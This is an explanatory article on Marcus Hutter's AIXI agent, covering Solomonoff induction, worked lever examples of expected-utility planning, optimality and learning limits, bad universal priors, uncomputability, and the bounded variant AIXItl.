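# AIXI: how it chooses its actions, and whether its utility function can change

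## Agents, programs and expected utility: the background

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. The agent starts with no particular knowledge of its environment, and the definition specifies its next action for any record of past experience. The agent scores possible futures by the reward they contain and takes the action with the highest average score. No step in the definition changes the scoring rule. Whether the agent's values can still change depends largely on what "values" means. Answering that requires explaining what an agent is in this theory, how it weighs an uncertain future, and where its probabilities come from.

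AIXI combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best action for an agent that knows the probabilities governing its world. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, predicts data when those probabilities are unknown. Hutter combined them in April 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, to cover cases where the designers know neither the goal nor the environment in advance. He called the model AIξ there, but by December, in *Towards a universal theory of artificial intelligence based on algorithmic probability* (Hutter, 2000), he was calling it AIXI. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* followed in 2005. The survey most often read as an introduction, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), reached print in 2007. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and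 Catt, 2024) covers the prerequisites at a gentler pace and adds the progress of the intervening twenty years. The early papers write y for an action and x for a percept. More recent work, such as *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), uses a and e, which are easier to tell apart.

### The cycle of action and percept

Time runs in cycles, numbered k = 1, 2, 3, …. In cycle k the agent sends out an action aₖ, such as a limb movement, and the environment returns a percept eₖ. The percept consists of an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward rₖ. The history h at the start of cycle k is the full record so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₖ₋₁eₖ₋₁, and a policy p is a rule that gives an action for every history. The theory allows the best action to depend on the whole history rather than just the latest percept, so two histories that differ only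 in their first percept may call for different actions a thousand cycles later.

Even tiny worlds allow many policies. With two possible actions, two possible percepts and three cycles, a policy must specify an action at the start, after each of the two possible first percepts, and after each of the four possible pairs of percepts. That makes seven decisions with two options each, so there are 2⁷ = 128 policies. Ten cycles give 1,023 decisions and 2¹⁰²³ policies. The number is still finite, and Hutter points out that if the environment were known and deterministic, one could find the best policy by checking them all. He regards this as unremarkable, because assuming a known environment removes everything difficult.

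Hutter models the environment, like the agent, as a program q that takes actions as input and outputs percepts. The agent's output tape is the environment's input tape, and vice versa. Each program also has a private work tape that the other cannot read or write. This separates the agent's memory from the world, whereas a physical computer's memory is part of the world.

Without rewards, the agent and its environment would be symmetrical, since each would be a program passing symbols to the other. Hutter wants rewards to break this symmetry because he expects that people will eventually be the agent's environment, and they want to decide what is good and bad rather than have the agent decide for them. The environment therefore supplies the reward as part of the percept it sends the agent. Rewards can be very sparse. In chess, for example, the agent might receive +1 for winning a game, −1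 for losing, and 0 on every other move.

### Scoring an uncertain future

A utility function u gives every history a score. In the original AIXI, the score is the sum of the rewards. When the agent chooses an action in cycle k, it considers the sum of the rewards still to come, rₖ + … + rₘ, where the horizon m is the last cycle that counts. Wyeth and Hutter allow u to come from a much wider class of functions of the history, so an agent's utility could, for example, depend on its observations without any reward signal.

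Summing rewards over many cycles greatly changes how an agent behaves. Hutter gives the example of an agent that plays a series of chess games and gets a reward only when it wins one. If it maximised only the next reward, it would play terribly, because on almost every turn it would get no reward whichever move it chose.

When the environment is uncertain, the agent cannot maximise utility itself, only its average over the possibilities, each weighted by its probability. This average is the expected utility. Suppose an agent has two levers and two pulls. The right lever always pays 3. The left lever either works, and then always pays 10, or is broken and always pays 0. The agent gives probability 0.2 to "works" and 0.8 to "broken". With a single pull to make, the left lever has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the right lever 3, so the agent should pull the right one. With two pulls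 the comparison is between whole policies:

| Policy | Total if left works (0.2) | Total if left is broken (0.8) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Right, then left | 13 | 3 | 5 |
| Left, then left | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Left, then left again only if it paid | 20 | 3 | 6.4 |

The last policy has the highest expected utility, so the agent starts with the lever that is probably broken. It needs no separate incentive to explore, because information from the first pull improves the choice of the second, and the expected utility already includes that improvement.

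### Short programs as likely hypotheses

The probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 were arbitrary. An agent meant to work in any environment needs a way to assign probabilities before it has observed anything, and AIXI takes its method from Solomonoff.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine, U, can imitate any other Turing machine if its input tape holds a suitable description of that machine. This description is a program q, a string of zeros and ones whose length in bits is written ℓ(q). With the right program, U can calculate anything that any computer can. A short program can produce a million ones in a row, but a typical random string of a million bits has no program much shorter than the string itself. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program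 that produces x.

Now let fair coin flips fill the input tape of U. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program q is 2^(−ℓ(q)). A program of 10 bits has a chance of 1 in 1,024, and each further bit halves it. This weighting is the universal prior. To predict a sequence, Solomonoff adds up the weights of all programs whose output begins with the data x seen so far:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every q for which U's output starts with x.

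The probability that the next symbol is 0 is then ξ(x0) / ξ(x). (The weights add up to somewhat less than one, which rescaling can repair.)

Suppose the data are 010101. One program, 10 bits long, prints 01 for ever, and another, 13 bits long, prints 010101 and then only ones. With only these two programs, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the shorter one, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 8/9. The lengths are invented, and a real calculation would include infinitely many other programs. If the next symbol is 0, the longer program drops out of the sum. All learning in this scheme consists of such eliminations. The scheme follows Occam's maxim, to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the observations, and Epicurus's, to keep every hypothesis that fits. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) sets the two side by side.

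A short argument shows that ξ predicts well when some program generates the sequence exactly. If the shortest such program has 100 bits, then ξ gives the sequence a weight of at least 2^(−100), however long the sequence runs. Each time ξ gives the correct next symbol a probability below one half, the weight of the sequence so far falls by more than half, so this can happen fewer than 100 times. Solomonoff proved a more general result for data that contain chance, assuming only that some program can compute the true probabilities μ. The expected squared gap between his predictions and μ, summed over all time, stays below a finite bound that grows with K(μ), so the gap shrinks to zero.

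Nobody can compute ξ exactly, because no general procedure can tell whether a given program will ever produce more output. The weights also depend on the choice of universal machine U. Choosing a different U changes the program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. For a predictor that only observes, the difference becomes negligible with enough data.

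The dependence on U is more troublesome for an agent. AIXI uses the same weights for environment programs, which take actions as input. In the lever problem, the universal prior would give the 4 to 1 odds against a working left lever if "works" needed a program two bits longer than "broken". If the program were four bits longer, the odds would be 16 to 1, and trying the left lever first would have an expected total reward of only 4, against 6 for pulling the right one twice. The agent would then pull the right lever, get the reward of 3 that both hypotheses predict, and learn nothing about the left one. A longer horizon would fix the problem here, since with seven pulls left, trying the left lever first has a slightly higher expected reward, but no such fix exists in general. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts earlier work by Jan Leike and Hutter showing that a universal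 prior can be so bad that AIXI never converges to acting optimally.

### Three things called "values"

With the original odds, if the agent pulls the left lever and gets 0, it pulls the right lever next. Someone watching might say that it used to prefer the left lever and has changed its values. Whether that is true depends on which of three things the remark is about.

The utility function still adds up rewards, as it did before the first pull, but the estimate of how well each action will score has changed. The expected utility of pulling the left lever once more has fallen from 2 to 0, because the agent has ruled out the hypothesis that the lever works. The agent therefore switches from left to right. The policy included this switch from the start, since it was to pull left again only if the first pull gave a reward.

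In Hutter's papers, as in most writing on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), the "value" of a policy is an estimate, the sum of rewards one should expect from following it, given the history. AIXI's values in this sense can change with every percept, but value drift means a change over time in the utility function that governs an agent's choices.

Beliefs about what earns reward are also part of the estimate, though in ordinary speech they sound like values. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as treating every computable reward function as a hypothesis about the world, just as it treats the world's dynamics. An agent of this kind may act for years as if its trainers rewarded speed, then find that they reward accuracy, and reorganise everything it does because it has learned this fact about them. This is also how Hutter could claim in 2000 to handle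 an unknown goal. The agent learns the goal through the rewards, while the instruction to add them up is in place from the first cycle.

Behaviour alone cannot show which kind of change has taken place. A second agent at the same levers might have had its utility function replaced with a count of how often it pulls the right lever, either by somebody else or by itself, if it can edit its own program. It would pull the right lever every time, just as the first agent now does. Telling them apart would require changing what they believe, for instance by repairing the left lever and letting both agents see it pay 10. If more pulls remain, the first agent will then go back to the left lever, while the second will keep pulling the right one.

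## How AIXI chooses an action

In his 2007 survey, Hutter defines AIXI in two forms that select the same action. The functional form compares whole policies, and he uses it later to build the computable variant AIXItl. The iterative form works through the future one cycle at a time, which makes it easier to calculate with.

### Comparing whole policies

In the functional form, the action in cycle k is

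```
aₖ = argmax_a  max_p  Σ_q  2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q)
```

The formula is easiest to read from the right. V(p, q) is the total reward, rₖ + … + rₘ, that the policy program p would collect from the environment program q from the present cycle k to the horizon m. The factor 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight that the universal prior gives to q. The score of p is the sum, Σ_q, of these weighted rewards over all environment programs that fit the history. A program q fits the history if, given the agent's past actions a₁…aₖ₋₁, it outputs exactly the percepts e₁…eₖ₋₁ that the agent received.

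The term max_p is the highest score of any eligible policy program p. A program is eligible if, given the percepts so far, it outputs the actions the agent actually took, followed by the candidate action a. The operator argmax_a then picks the action whose best eligible program has the highest score. Any rule can be used to break ties.

The sum is an expected reward only after it is divided by the total weight of the environment programs that still fit the history. Hutter omits the division because the divisor is the same for every p and so cannot affect which p is chosen. Requiring p to reproduce the agent's past actions also excludes no future behaviour, because for any program that would have acted differently in the past, there is another that copies the agent's past actions and then behaves like the original from cycle k onwards.

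An environment program q is only a hypothesis about the world, and a policy program p is only a candidate behaviour. AIXI averages over q because the true environment is unknown, and it maximises over p because it can choose its behaviour. The length of q sets the weight of the hypothesis, but the length of p does not appear in the formula, so a billion-bit policy is not penalised relative to a ten-bit one. Policy programs here make no predictions, including about their own value. Programs selected by their estimates of their own value first appear in AIXItl.

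The environment programs are deterministic, but AIXI can still handle chance. A world that tosses a fair coin in every cycle corresponds to a large family of programs, each with a different sequence of tosses written into its code. Each further toss adds one bit to a program and halves its weight, so AIXI assigns heads and tails equal probability at every step.

One cycle of AIXI looks like this in pseudocode:

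```
given the history h at the start of cycle k:

    for each policy program p that reproduces the actions in h:
        score(p) = 0
        for each environment program q that reproduces the percepts in h:
            let p and q interact from cycle k to cycle m
            R = sum of the rewards that q outputs in those cycles
            score(p) = score(p) + 2^(-length(q)) * R

    best = the p with the highest score
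    perform the action that best outputs for cycle k
    receive the percept, and add the action and the percept to h
```

Both loops run over infinitely many programs, so this describes a calculation without being a program that anyone could run. AIXI uses only the next action of the winning policy and repeats the whole comparison in the following cycle. As long as m stays the same, the repetition confirms the original plan, because the plan already specified what to do after each possible percept. (Horizons that shift as the agent goes along can break this agreement.)

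### Two levers and three hypotheses

Suppose an agent has two levers, L and R, and two cycles to act in. Only three environment programs exist, and they are 2, 3 and 3 bits long, so their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

| Environment program | Weight | L pays | R pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| q₂ | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| q₃ | 1/8 | 0.6 | 1 |

The formula gives these scores:

| Policy | Total under q₁ | Total under q₂ | Total under q₃ | Score |
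|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, then R if it paid, otherwise L | 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 0.65 |
| L, then L if it paid, otherwise R | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.575 |
| Always R | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Always L | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.45 |

The other four policies, such as "L, then R whatever happens", score between 0.325 and 0.475. The highest-scoring policy, at 0.65, starts with R, so AIXI pulls R. The weights add up to one half, so this policy's expected total reward is 0.65 divided by one half, or 1.3.

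The most likely single hypothesis is q₁, under which L is the better lever and R gives no reward. An agent that acted only on its most likely hypothesis would pull L. AIXI pulls R because q₂ and q₃ together have as much weight as q₁, and both predict that R gives a reward of 1.

Suppose R gives a reward of 0. Both q₂ and q₃ predicted a reward of 1, so they no longer reproduce the history and drop out of the sum. Only q₁ remains in the second cycle, and under q₁ lever L gives 0.6 while R gives 0, so AIXI switches to L. If R gives 1 instead, q₁ drops out. For the remaining cycle, R scores 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25 and L scores 0.6 × 1/8 = 0.075, so AIXI pulls R again.

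After a reward of 1, AIXI cannot tell q₂ from q₃, because their predictions differ only for L, which it has no reason to pull. Not knowing which is true doesn't reduce its reward here, since R is the better lever under both hypotheses, but the same kind of gap in its knowledge causes most of AIXI's failures in harder environments.

### Working through the future cycle by cycle

The iterative form replaces the search over policies with alternating steps:

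```
aₖ = argmax_aₖ Σ_eₖ  max_aₖ₊₁ Σ_eₖ₊₁  …  max_aₘ Σ_eₘ  (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(h aₖeₖ…aₘeₘ)
```

Here ξ(h aₖeₖ…aₘeₘ) is the total weight of all environment programs that reproduce the history h and would then respond to the actions aₖ…aₘ with the percepts eₖ…eₘ. It extends Solomonoff's sum to programs that take actions as input. Each Σ runs over the percepts that could arrive in a cycle, and each max runs over the actions the agent could take. The max and Σ operators alternate in chronological order because the agent sees eₖ before choosing aₖ₊₁ and can adapt to it. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax.

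The calculation starts at the last cycle and works backwards. In the lever example there are four situations in which the agent might have to make its second choice. The last two columns give the total reward over both cycles, weighted by the hypotheses that remain:

| First action | First reward | Programs left | Then L | Then R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | q₁ | **0.15** | 0 |
| R | 1 | q₂, q₃ | 0.325 | **0.5** |
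| L | 0 | q₂ | 0 | **0.125** |
| L | 0.6 | q₁, q₃ | **0.45** | 0.35 |

To score the best policy that starts with a given action, we add the better entry from each row with that first action. The score is 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65 for R and 0.125 + 0.45 = 0.575 for L.

The agreement holds in general because a policy assigns one action to each situation the agent might reach, and the action chosen in one row of the table does not restrict the choice in any other. The best total over a set of rows is therefore the sum of each row's best entry, so optimising each situation separately gives the best policy.

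Hypotheses that have produced the same percepts so far must share a row, because the agent cannot tell them apart and so must act the same way under all of them. If it could choose a separate policy for each hypothesis, it would collect 1.2 under q₁ and 2 under each of q₂ and q₃, for a weighted total of 0.8. The agent loses 0.15, the difference between 0.8 and 0.65, because it does not know which world it is in.

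The tree of possible futures grows quickly. With two possible actions and two possible percepts per cycle, ten cycles give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible continuations, and an agent with a camera would have far more possible percepts per cycle. Most reinforcement learning methods keep the calculation manageable by assuming that the world has a limited number of recurring states, so that the agent can learn what to do in each one. AIXI instead treats the complete history as the state, so no state ever recurs.

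Recent papers usually state the definition more compactly. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) combines all environments into one "mixture environment", in which the probability of each percept is the weighted average of its probabilities under the individual environments. It defines AIXI as the optimal policy in that mixture. In this version, the environments may be probabilistic, and the weights may come from any prior that gives every environment a positive weight. The paper also presents a new model-free agent, AIQI, which works with the total reward over the next H cycles, rounded to a fixed precision, instead of predicting percepts and planning through them.

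### Optimal on average, and Pareto optimal

AIXI is, by construction, optimal on average. *From AGI to ASI* states that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, though other agents may do better in particular environments. In the lever example, the policy that starts with L collects 1.2 under q₁, twice AIXI's 0.6.

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is because every environment has a positive weight, so a policy that did better than AIXI in one environment and no worse in the others would have a higher weighted average, which is impossible because AIXI has the highest.

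With only three hypotheses, Pareto optimality rules out some bad policies. "Always R" collects 0, 2 and 2 under q₁, q₂ and q₃, while AIXI's policy collects 0.6, 2 and 2. "Always R" is not Pareto optimal because AIXI's policy does better under q₁ and equally well under the other two.

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that when the hypotheses include every computable environment, every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that ignores its percepts. Suppose a fourth program, q₄, gives no reward in the first cycle and then gives 1 for R and 0 for L. After getting nothing from R, "always R" pulls R again and gets 1, while AIXI's policy switches to L and gets nothing. "Always R" does better in q₄, so AIXI's policy no longer does at least as well in every environment. Leike and Hutter call such programs "buddy environments". One exists for any policy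 and any rival, because wherever the two first choose different actions, some computable environment rewards the policy's choice forever and punishes the rival's.

In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter turned this weighted average into a measure of intelligence. An agent's score is its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, provided that the measure and the agent use the same universal machine. Leike and Hutter showed what can happen when the machines differ. For any AIXI, there is an environment in which its first action leads to zero reward forever and every other first action leads to full reward forever. Some universal machine gives this environment nearly all the weight, and under the resulting prior that AIXI scores close to zero while almost any alternative scores close to the maximum.

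### Heaven, hell and the limits of learning

A good average score would matter more if AIXI also learned to do well in whatever environment it was in. Solomonoff's theorem provides something close to this for a predictor, but Hutter's example of heaven and hell shows that no comparable guarantee is possible for an agent.

The agent has two actions, 0 and 1. In one environment, starting with 0 leads to heaven, where every reward is 1, and starting with 1 leads to hell, where every reward is 0. In the other environment, the outcomes are reversed. Later actions have no effect in either environment. An agent that knew which environment it was in would collect a total reward of m over m cycles. Without that knowledge it has to guess, and either first action earns nothing in one of the two environments. More computing power or patience would not help, because the agent can only find out which environment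 it is in by taking its first action, which it cannot undo.

Even where mistakes are reversible, an agent can need far longer than a predictor. Hutter considers environments in which exactly one action out of a large number is correct. An example is a safe with 2²⁰ possible codes, where the only feedback is whether the safe opened. In the worst case, any agent that does not already know the code will try 1,048,575 wrong codes first. A predictor facing a sequence that takes about 20 bits to describe makes on the order of 20 errors, because it receives the correct symbol after every guess, whereas the agent's feedback depends on which code it tried.

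Hutter argued that judging the agent by the heaven-and-hell example is too harsh, because one uninformed decision counts as the loss of all m rewards. He suggested counting the wrong decisions in the agent's actual history instead, and conjectured that AIXI's share of wrong decisions would shrink to zero in every relevant environment, though he left open that some strange environments might be exceptions. Laurent Orseau later showed that AIXI fails to approach optimal behaviour in some computable environments.

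AIXI provably learns to predict the consequences of its own behaviour. As it follows its policy, its estimate of the reward that policy will bring converges to the true value. This guarantee doesn't cover actions AIXI never takes, so it may learn to predict the reward from a mediocre policy accurately while still misjudging better ones.

Stronger guarantees are available for agents that consider a narrower range of environments, such as ergodic Markov decision processes. In these, the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always get from any state to any other. An agent that averages over only these environments, and whose horizon grows without limit, converges to optimal behaviour. AIXI averages over all computable environments, so this result does not apply to it, even when its actual environment is an ergodic Markov decision process. Wyeth and Hutter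 still describe such guarantees as difficult to prove for universal agents, because these agents cannot rely on the usual simplifying assumptions.

### Priors under which AIXI never explores

Whether these failures extend beyond a few contrived worlds depends on the universal machine that sets the program lengths. Leike and Hutter constructed machines for which AIXI explores very badly.

Their most damaging example is the "dogmatic prior". Choose any computable policy π, however foolish. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments, and scale rewards so that the value of a policy always lies between 0 and 1. Now define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives reward 0 for ever after the first departure from π. Because π is computable, ν is a legitimate hypothesis that AIXI has to consider anyway. The dogmatic prior just gives it a great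 deal of weight:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, where ε is a small positive number.

As long as the agent follows π, both parts of this mixture predict the same percepts with the same probabilities, so experience cannot shift weight from one to the other. The share of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, the agent remains 99% sure that any departure from π leads to hell, so the expected value of departing is at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099. If the expected value of following π is above 0.01, following it is the only optimal choice, and AIXI continues to do so.

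AIXI could refute ν only by departing from π, which it doesn't do because it expects to lose too much reward. It weighs the value of information correctly given its prior, but under that prior the experiment looks disastrous. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, π predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong. AIXI does the same and earns an average reward of 1/3 per bit, whereas guessing at random would earn 1/2. In another, AIXI faces a row of gambling machines and can stay forever with any machine that pays something. The effect vanishes if the horizon is a single cycle, because AIXI then cares only about the next reward and a threat about the future cannot influence it.

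The agent does not value π for its own sake. If the expected reward from following π fell low enough, the agent would have little to lose by abandoning it and could do so.

Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior" for an agent with a finite lifetime of m cycles and two actions, L and R. Each program on the corresponding machine begins with m extra bits, and each bit determines whether the meanings of L and R are swapped in one cycle. For every environment in which L is rewarded in some cycle, there is therefore another with equal weight in which R is rewarded instead. These differences cancel out, so all policies have the same expected reward and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

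Leike and Hutter concede that both machines are unnatural choices. The indifference prior looks artificial because its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime and the construction fails if the lifetime grows. The dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss, since with ε = 0.01 a program from the ordinary machine needs only about seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. This many extra bits would cause a predictor to make a handful of additional errors, but they can cause AIXI to follow π for its entire lifetime.

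A rule that excluded bad machines would solve the problem, but no one has found a satisfactory one. Such a rule could require that the chosen machine and some reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program, but the result would still depend on the choice of reference machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid an arbitrary choice by letting universal machines simulate one another at random and looking for a stable distribution over them, but he found that none exists. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on its universal machine.

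Another remedy is to force the agent to explore. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp follows the Bayesian plan most of the time but sometimes explores deliberately for a period. With any universal machine, the average gap between its expected reward and the best available shrinks to zero in every computable environment, which is not guaranteed for AIXI. However, BayesExp must sometimes take actions even when it assigns a high probability to their being extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee is also limited because it compares the agent only with the best policy from its current situation. An agent that has fallen into hell still meets it, since no policy could do better from there.

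### Why no computer can run AIXI

AIXI's definition ignores computing time. Hutter gives the example of AIXI receiving an encrypted message and the public key used to encrypt it. Decrypting the message requires finding the prime factors of a very large number, which would take any known method on an ordinary computer impractically long. The task is easy for AIXI because the key determines the factors and a short program can eventually find them. In the theory, difficulty depends only on how many cycles of interaction the agent needs to learn something, and here it needs very few. Hutter regards separating this number from computing time as one of the main ideas that made an elegant theory possible.

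AIXI would be uncomputable even with no limit on computing time, mainly because no general method can tell whether a program that has stopped producing output will ever produce more. This is a form of the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936, and it also makes ξ uncomputable for a predictor. Running all programs for longer and longer raises the estimate of ξ towards its true value, but one can never tell how far the estimate still is from that value. The infinite number of environment programs is a lesser difficulty, since very long programs have very little weight and one might hope to stop after the first few trillion.

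Some uncomputable functions are "limit computable", meaning that a procedure can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the correct one, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because this is the limit of what an ordinary computer can approximate. They prove that AIXI by default is not. This result is more pessimistic than Hutter's earlier description of AIXI as "only asymptotically computable".

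Ties between actions are part of what makes AIXI's choice hard to compute. Suppose two actions have exactly the same expected reward, and a computer approximates both values ever more closely. The estimates might be 0.6502 and 0.6499, then 0.65001 and 0.65003, and so on without end. No finite amount of precision proves that the values are equal, and the action with the higher estimate may keep changing. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), classifies the difficulty using a hierarchy of uncomputability, in which each level requires the ability to solve the halting problem for the level below. Its upper bound for choosing an exactly optimal action is one level higher than its bound for calculating the values. The extra level disappears if the agent may choose any action whose value is within some tolerance ε of the best, because either of two nearly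 tied actions is then acceptable.

Leike and Hutter used this tolerance to define a version of AIXI that is limit computable, even with an infinite horizon, and whose expected reward is within ε of the maximum. A computer could run a procedure whose output eventually settles on this agent's choices. But it could not confirm at any given moment that the output had settled, because finding a policy within ε of the best is undecidable.

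An agent that must act by a deadline needs a definition a computer can finish evaluating. According to *From AGI to ASI*, brute-force approximations of AIXI would need very rapidly growing computing resources for steady gains in intelligence. Hutter's AIXItl, one of the earliest attempts at an approximation, limits the length and running time of the programs it considers and compares them by their own value estimates, which must be proved.

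## AIXItl: programs that propose actions and compete on proven value

AIXItl replaces AIXI's search over all policies with a comparison of finitely many programs, each at most l bits long and limited to t computing steps per cycle. In each cycle, every program proposes an action and outputs a prediction of how much reward will follow. AIXItl performs the action with the highest predicted reward.

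Hutter first considered a more direct approach, which keeps AIXI's formula and limits the environment programs instead. The sum then covers only hypotheses of at most l bits that need at most t steps, so a computer can finish it. But the agent still has to work through the whole tree of possible futures. With h cycles left to the horizon, this takes on the order of

(number of actions × number of percepts)^h · 2^l · t

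steps per cycle. In return, the agent is sure to do well only in comparison with agents that search the same tree by brute force. In chess, as Hutter points out, a brute-force player with a reasonable amount of time is very poor. He wanted an agent that could match any program within the limits, including programs that find good moves without searching everything.

Hutter therefore applied the limits to the policy programs. In his first report of 2000, he calls this a "best vote", in which a single program decides. He calls the rejected approach a "weighted majority", in which all hypotheses contribute to the decision according to their weights.

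Ideally, such an agent would need only t steps per cycle and still perform as well as every program that runs in t steps. Hutter suspects that no such agent exists, so he settles for one that is slower by a factor of about 2^l, the number of programs to run. He compares the idea to monkeys at typewriters, where one monkey eventually writes Shakespeare and the difficult part is recognising which one.

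### Claims that never exceed the true value

The ideal measure of a program p is its score in AIXI's functional form. Nobody can compute this score, so Hutter has each program supply its own estimate w along with its action. Without further conditions, the program with the largest number would win, whatever its actions were worth. Hutter therefore requires that a program never overrate itself. He calls this condition VA(p), for "valid approximation":

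```
VA(p):  in every cycle k and after every history h,

        wₖ  ≤  Σ_q  2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q)
```

The right-hand side is the program's true value, where "true" means correct under the universal prior, so a valid claim can still be too high in the actual world. In the earlier example with levers L and R, the weights added to one half, so a claim of 0.4 corresponds to an expected total reward of 0.8. This claim is valid for the policy that starts with R and then adapts, but that policy receives a total reward of only 0.6 if the actual environment is q₁.

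Hutter asks for a lower bound because the true value can only be approached from below. Suppose a computer evaluates "R, then R if it paid, otherwise L" by running one environment program after another. After q₂ the sum is 2 × 1/8 = 0.25. Adding q₁ raises it to 0.4, and q₃ raises it to 0.65. As long as rewards are never negative, every partial sum is a valid claim, because the remaining programs cannot lower it. An upper bound is much harder to establish when there are infinitely many environment programs, since some that have produced no output yet may still add to the sum.

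Stopping such a calculation after i steps gives a program whose claims are provably valid. Hutter argues that these claims come arbitrarily close to the highest value any policy can achieve as i grows. Some cycles need many more steps than others, but he considers this harmless because AIXItl can select a different program in each cycle.

A program can also take shortcuts in justifying its claims. The environment programs that contribute most to the true value are short but may be very slow. If a longer, faster program provably gives the same output, a proof can establish the slow program's output without anyone running it. A program can also check its claim in every cycle and output 0 whenever the check fails. Proving VA(p) for such a program is easy, because the proof only has to show that the code contains the check.

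### The nine steps

Hutter's algorithm takes a third limit besides t and l, the maximum proof length l_P. Its nine steps are:

1. Generate every binary string of length l_P and read each as a proof in a fixed system of formal logic. Keep every program p for which some string proves VA(p).
2. Discard all programs longer than l bits.
3. Give the remaining programs a time limit. If a program does not output its claim and action within t steps, stop it, set its claim for that cycle to 0 and substitute an arbitrary action.
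4. Begin with cycle k = 1.
5. Run every remaining program on the history so far, and write its claim and proposed action to a separate tape.
6. Select the program with the highest claim.
7. Perform the action that this program proposes.
8. Receive the percept from the environment.
9. Go on to the next cycle and return to step 5.

Steps 1 to 3 happen only once, so the list of programs stays the same for the agent's whole lifetime. Each program keeps its work tape from one cycle to the next and can build on its earlier calculations. Hutter considers this essential because he doubts that any practically interesting AI system starts thinking from scratch in every cycle.

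The history in step 5 includes the actions that AIXItl took, which a given program may never have proposed. AIXI's formula includes only programs that reproduce the agent's past actions. This restriction does no harm when programs can have any length, but with a limit of l bits, a program that reproduces those actions and then behaves as desired may be too long. Hutter therefore lets every program compete in every cycle, since a program that would have acted differently in the past may still have the best proposal now.

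The claim of 0 in step 3 is a safe lower bound only if rewards are never negative. Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, notes that AIXItl, unlike AIXI, needs this restriction, and describes the restriction as easy to amend.

### A worse action with a better proof

The levers show how the contest can go wrong. Suppose three programs apply for the first of the two pulls:

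| Program | True value | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, then L if it paid, otherwise R | 0.575 | 0.5 | Proven, and wins |
| Always R | 0.5 | 0.9 | Excluded in step 1 |
| R, then R if it paid, otherwise L | 0.65 | 0.4 | Proven, but loses |

"Always R" fails because its claim is false, and a sound system of logic contains no proof of a false statement. VA(p) covers every cycle and every possible history, so a single excessive claim would exclude a program even if all its other claims were accurate.

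The other two programs both make valid claims, but the claim of the program that starts with L is closer to its true value. That program might evaluate all three environments and round 0.575 down to 0.5. The program that starts with R might run out of time after q₂ and q₁ and claim only 0.4. AIXItl therefore pulls L, although AIXI would pull R. A version of the R program that also evaluates q₃ could claim the full 0.65 and win. It can compete only if it fits within l bits and t steps, and a proof of its validity fits within l_P bits.

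AIXItl treats two programs with identical actions and different claims as separate competitors, so "always R" can also compete again with a lower claim. A version that claims 0.45 passes the proof test but loses the first cycle to the program that claims 0.5.

### What Hutter's theorem guarantees, and at what cost

According to Theorem 14 in Hutter's survey, AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program p that is at most l bits long, needs at most t steps per cycle and has a proof of VA(p) of length at most l_P. Hutter defines one program as effectively more or equally intelligent than another if its claim is at least as high in every cycle and after every history. AIXItl adopts the highest claim available, so the theorem follows almost directly from step 6.

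A program can count as effectively more intelligent under this definition without having the higher true value. In the lever example, AIXItl counts as effectively more intelligent than the program that starts with R, because 0.5 is more than 0.4, even though the other program would collect more reward on average. Hutter sums up the theorem by saying that if a computable solution to some or all AI problems exists, AIXItl is such a solution. This holds only if the existing solution can also justify its actions with high claims, and if a short enough proof shows that those claims are valid.

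The theorem also states three costs, each up to a constant factor:

| Quantity | Order of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Computing time per cycle | 2^l · t |
| Setup time, once | l_P² · 2^(l_P) |
| Length of AIXItl's own code | log(l · t · l_P) |

Suppose l is 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, and each program gets a millionth of a second per cycle. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs, so a computer that runs them one after another needs about 4 × 10¹⁶ years for a single cycle. The setup takes far longer, because a proof about a program normally has to be much longer than the program. Even with proofs of only 1,000 bits, there are about 10³⁰¹ strings to check, and each takes about a million steps.

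AIXItl's own code, by contrast, is short, because it consists of a fixed routine and the three numbers l, t and l_P. But the routine takes so long to run that AIXItl could never be one of the programs it runs.

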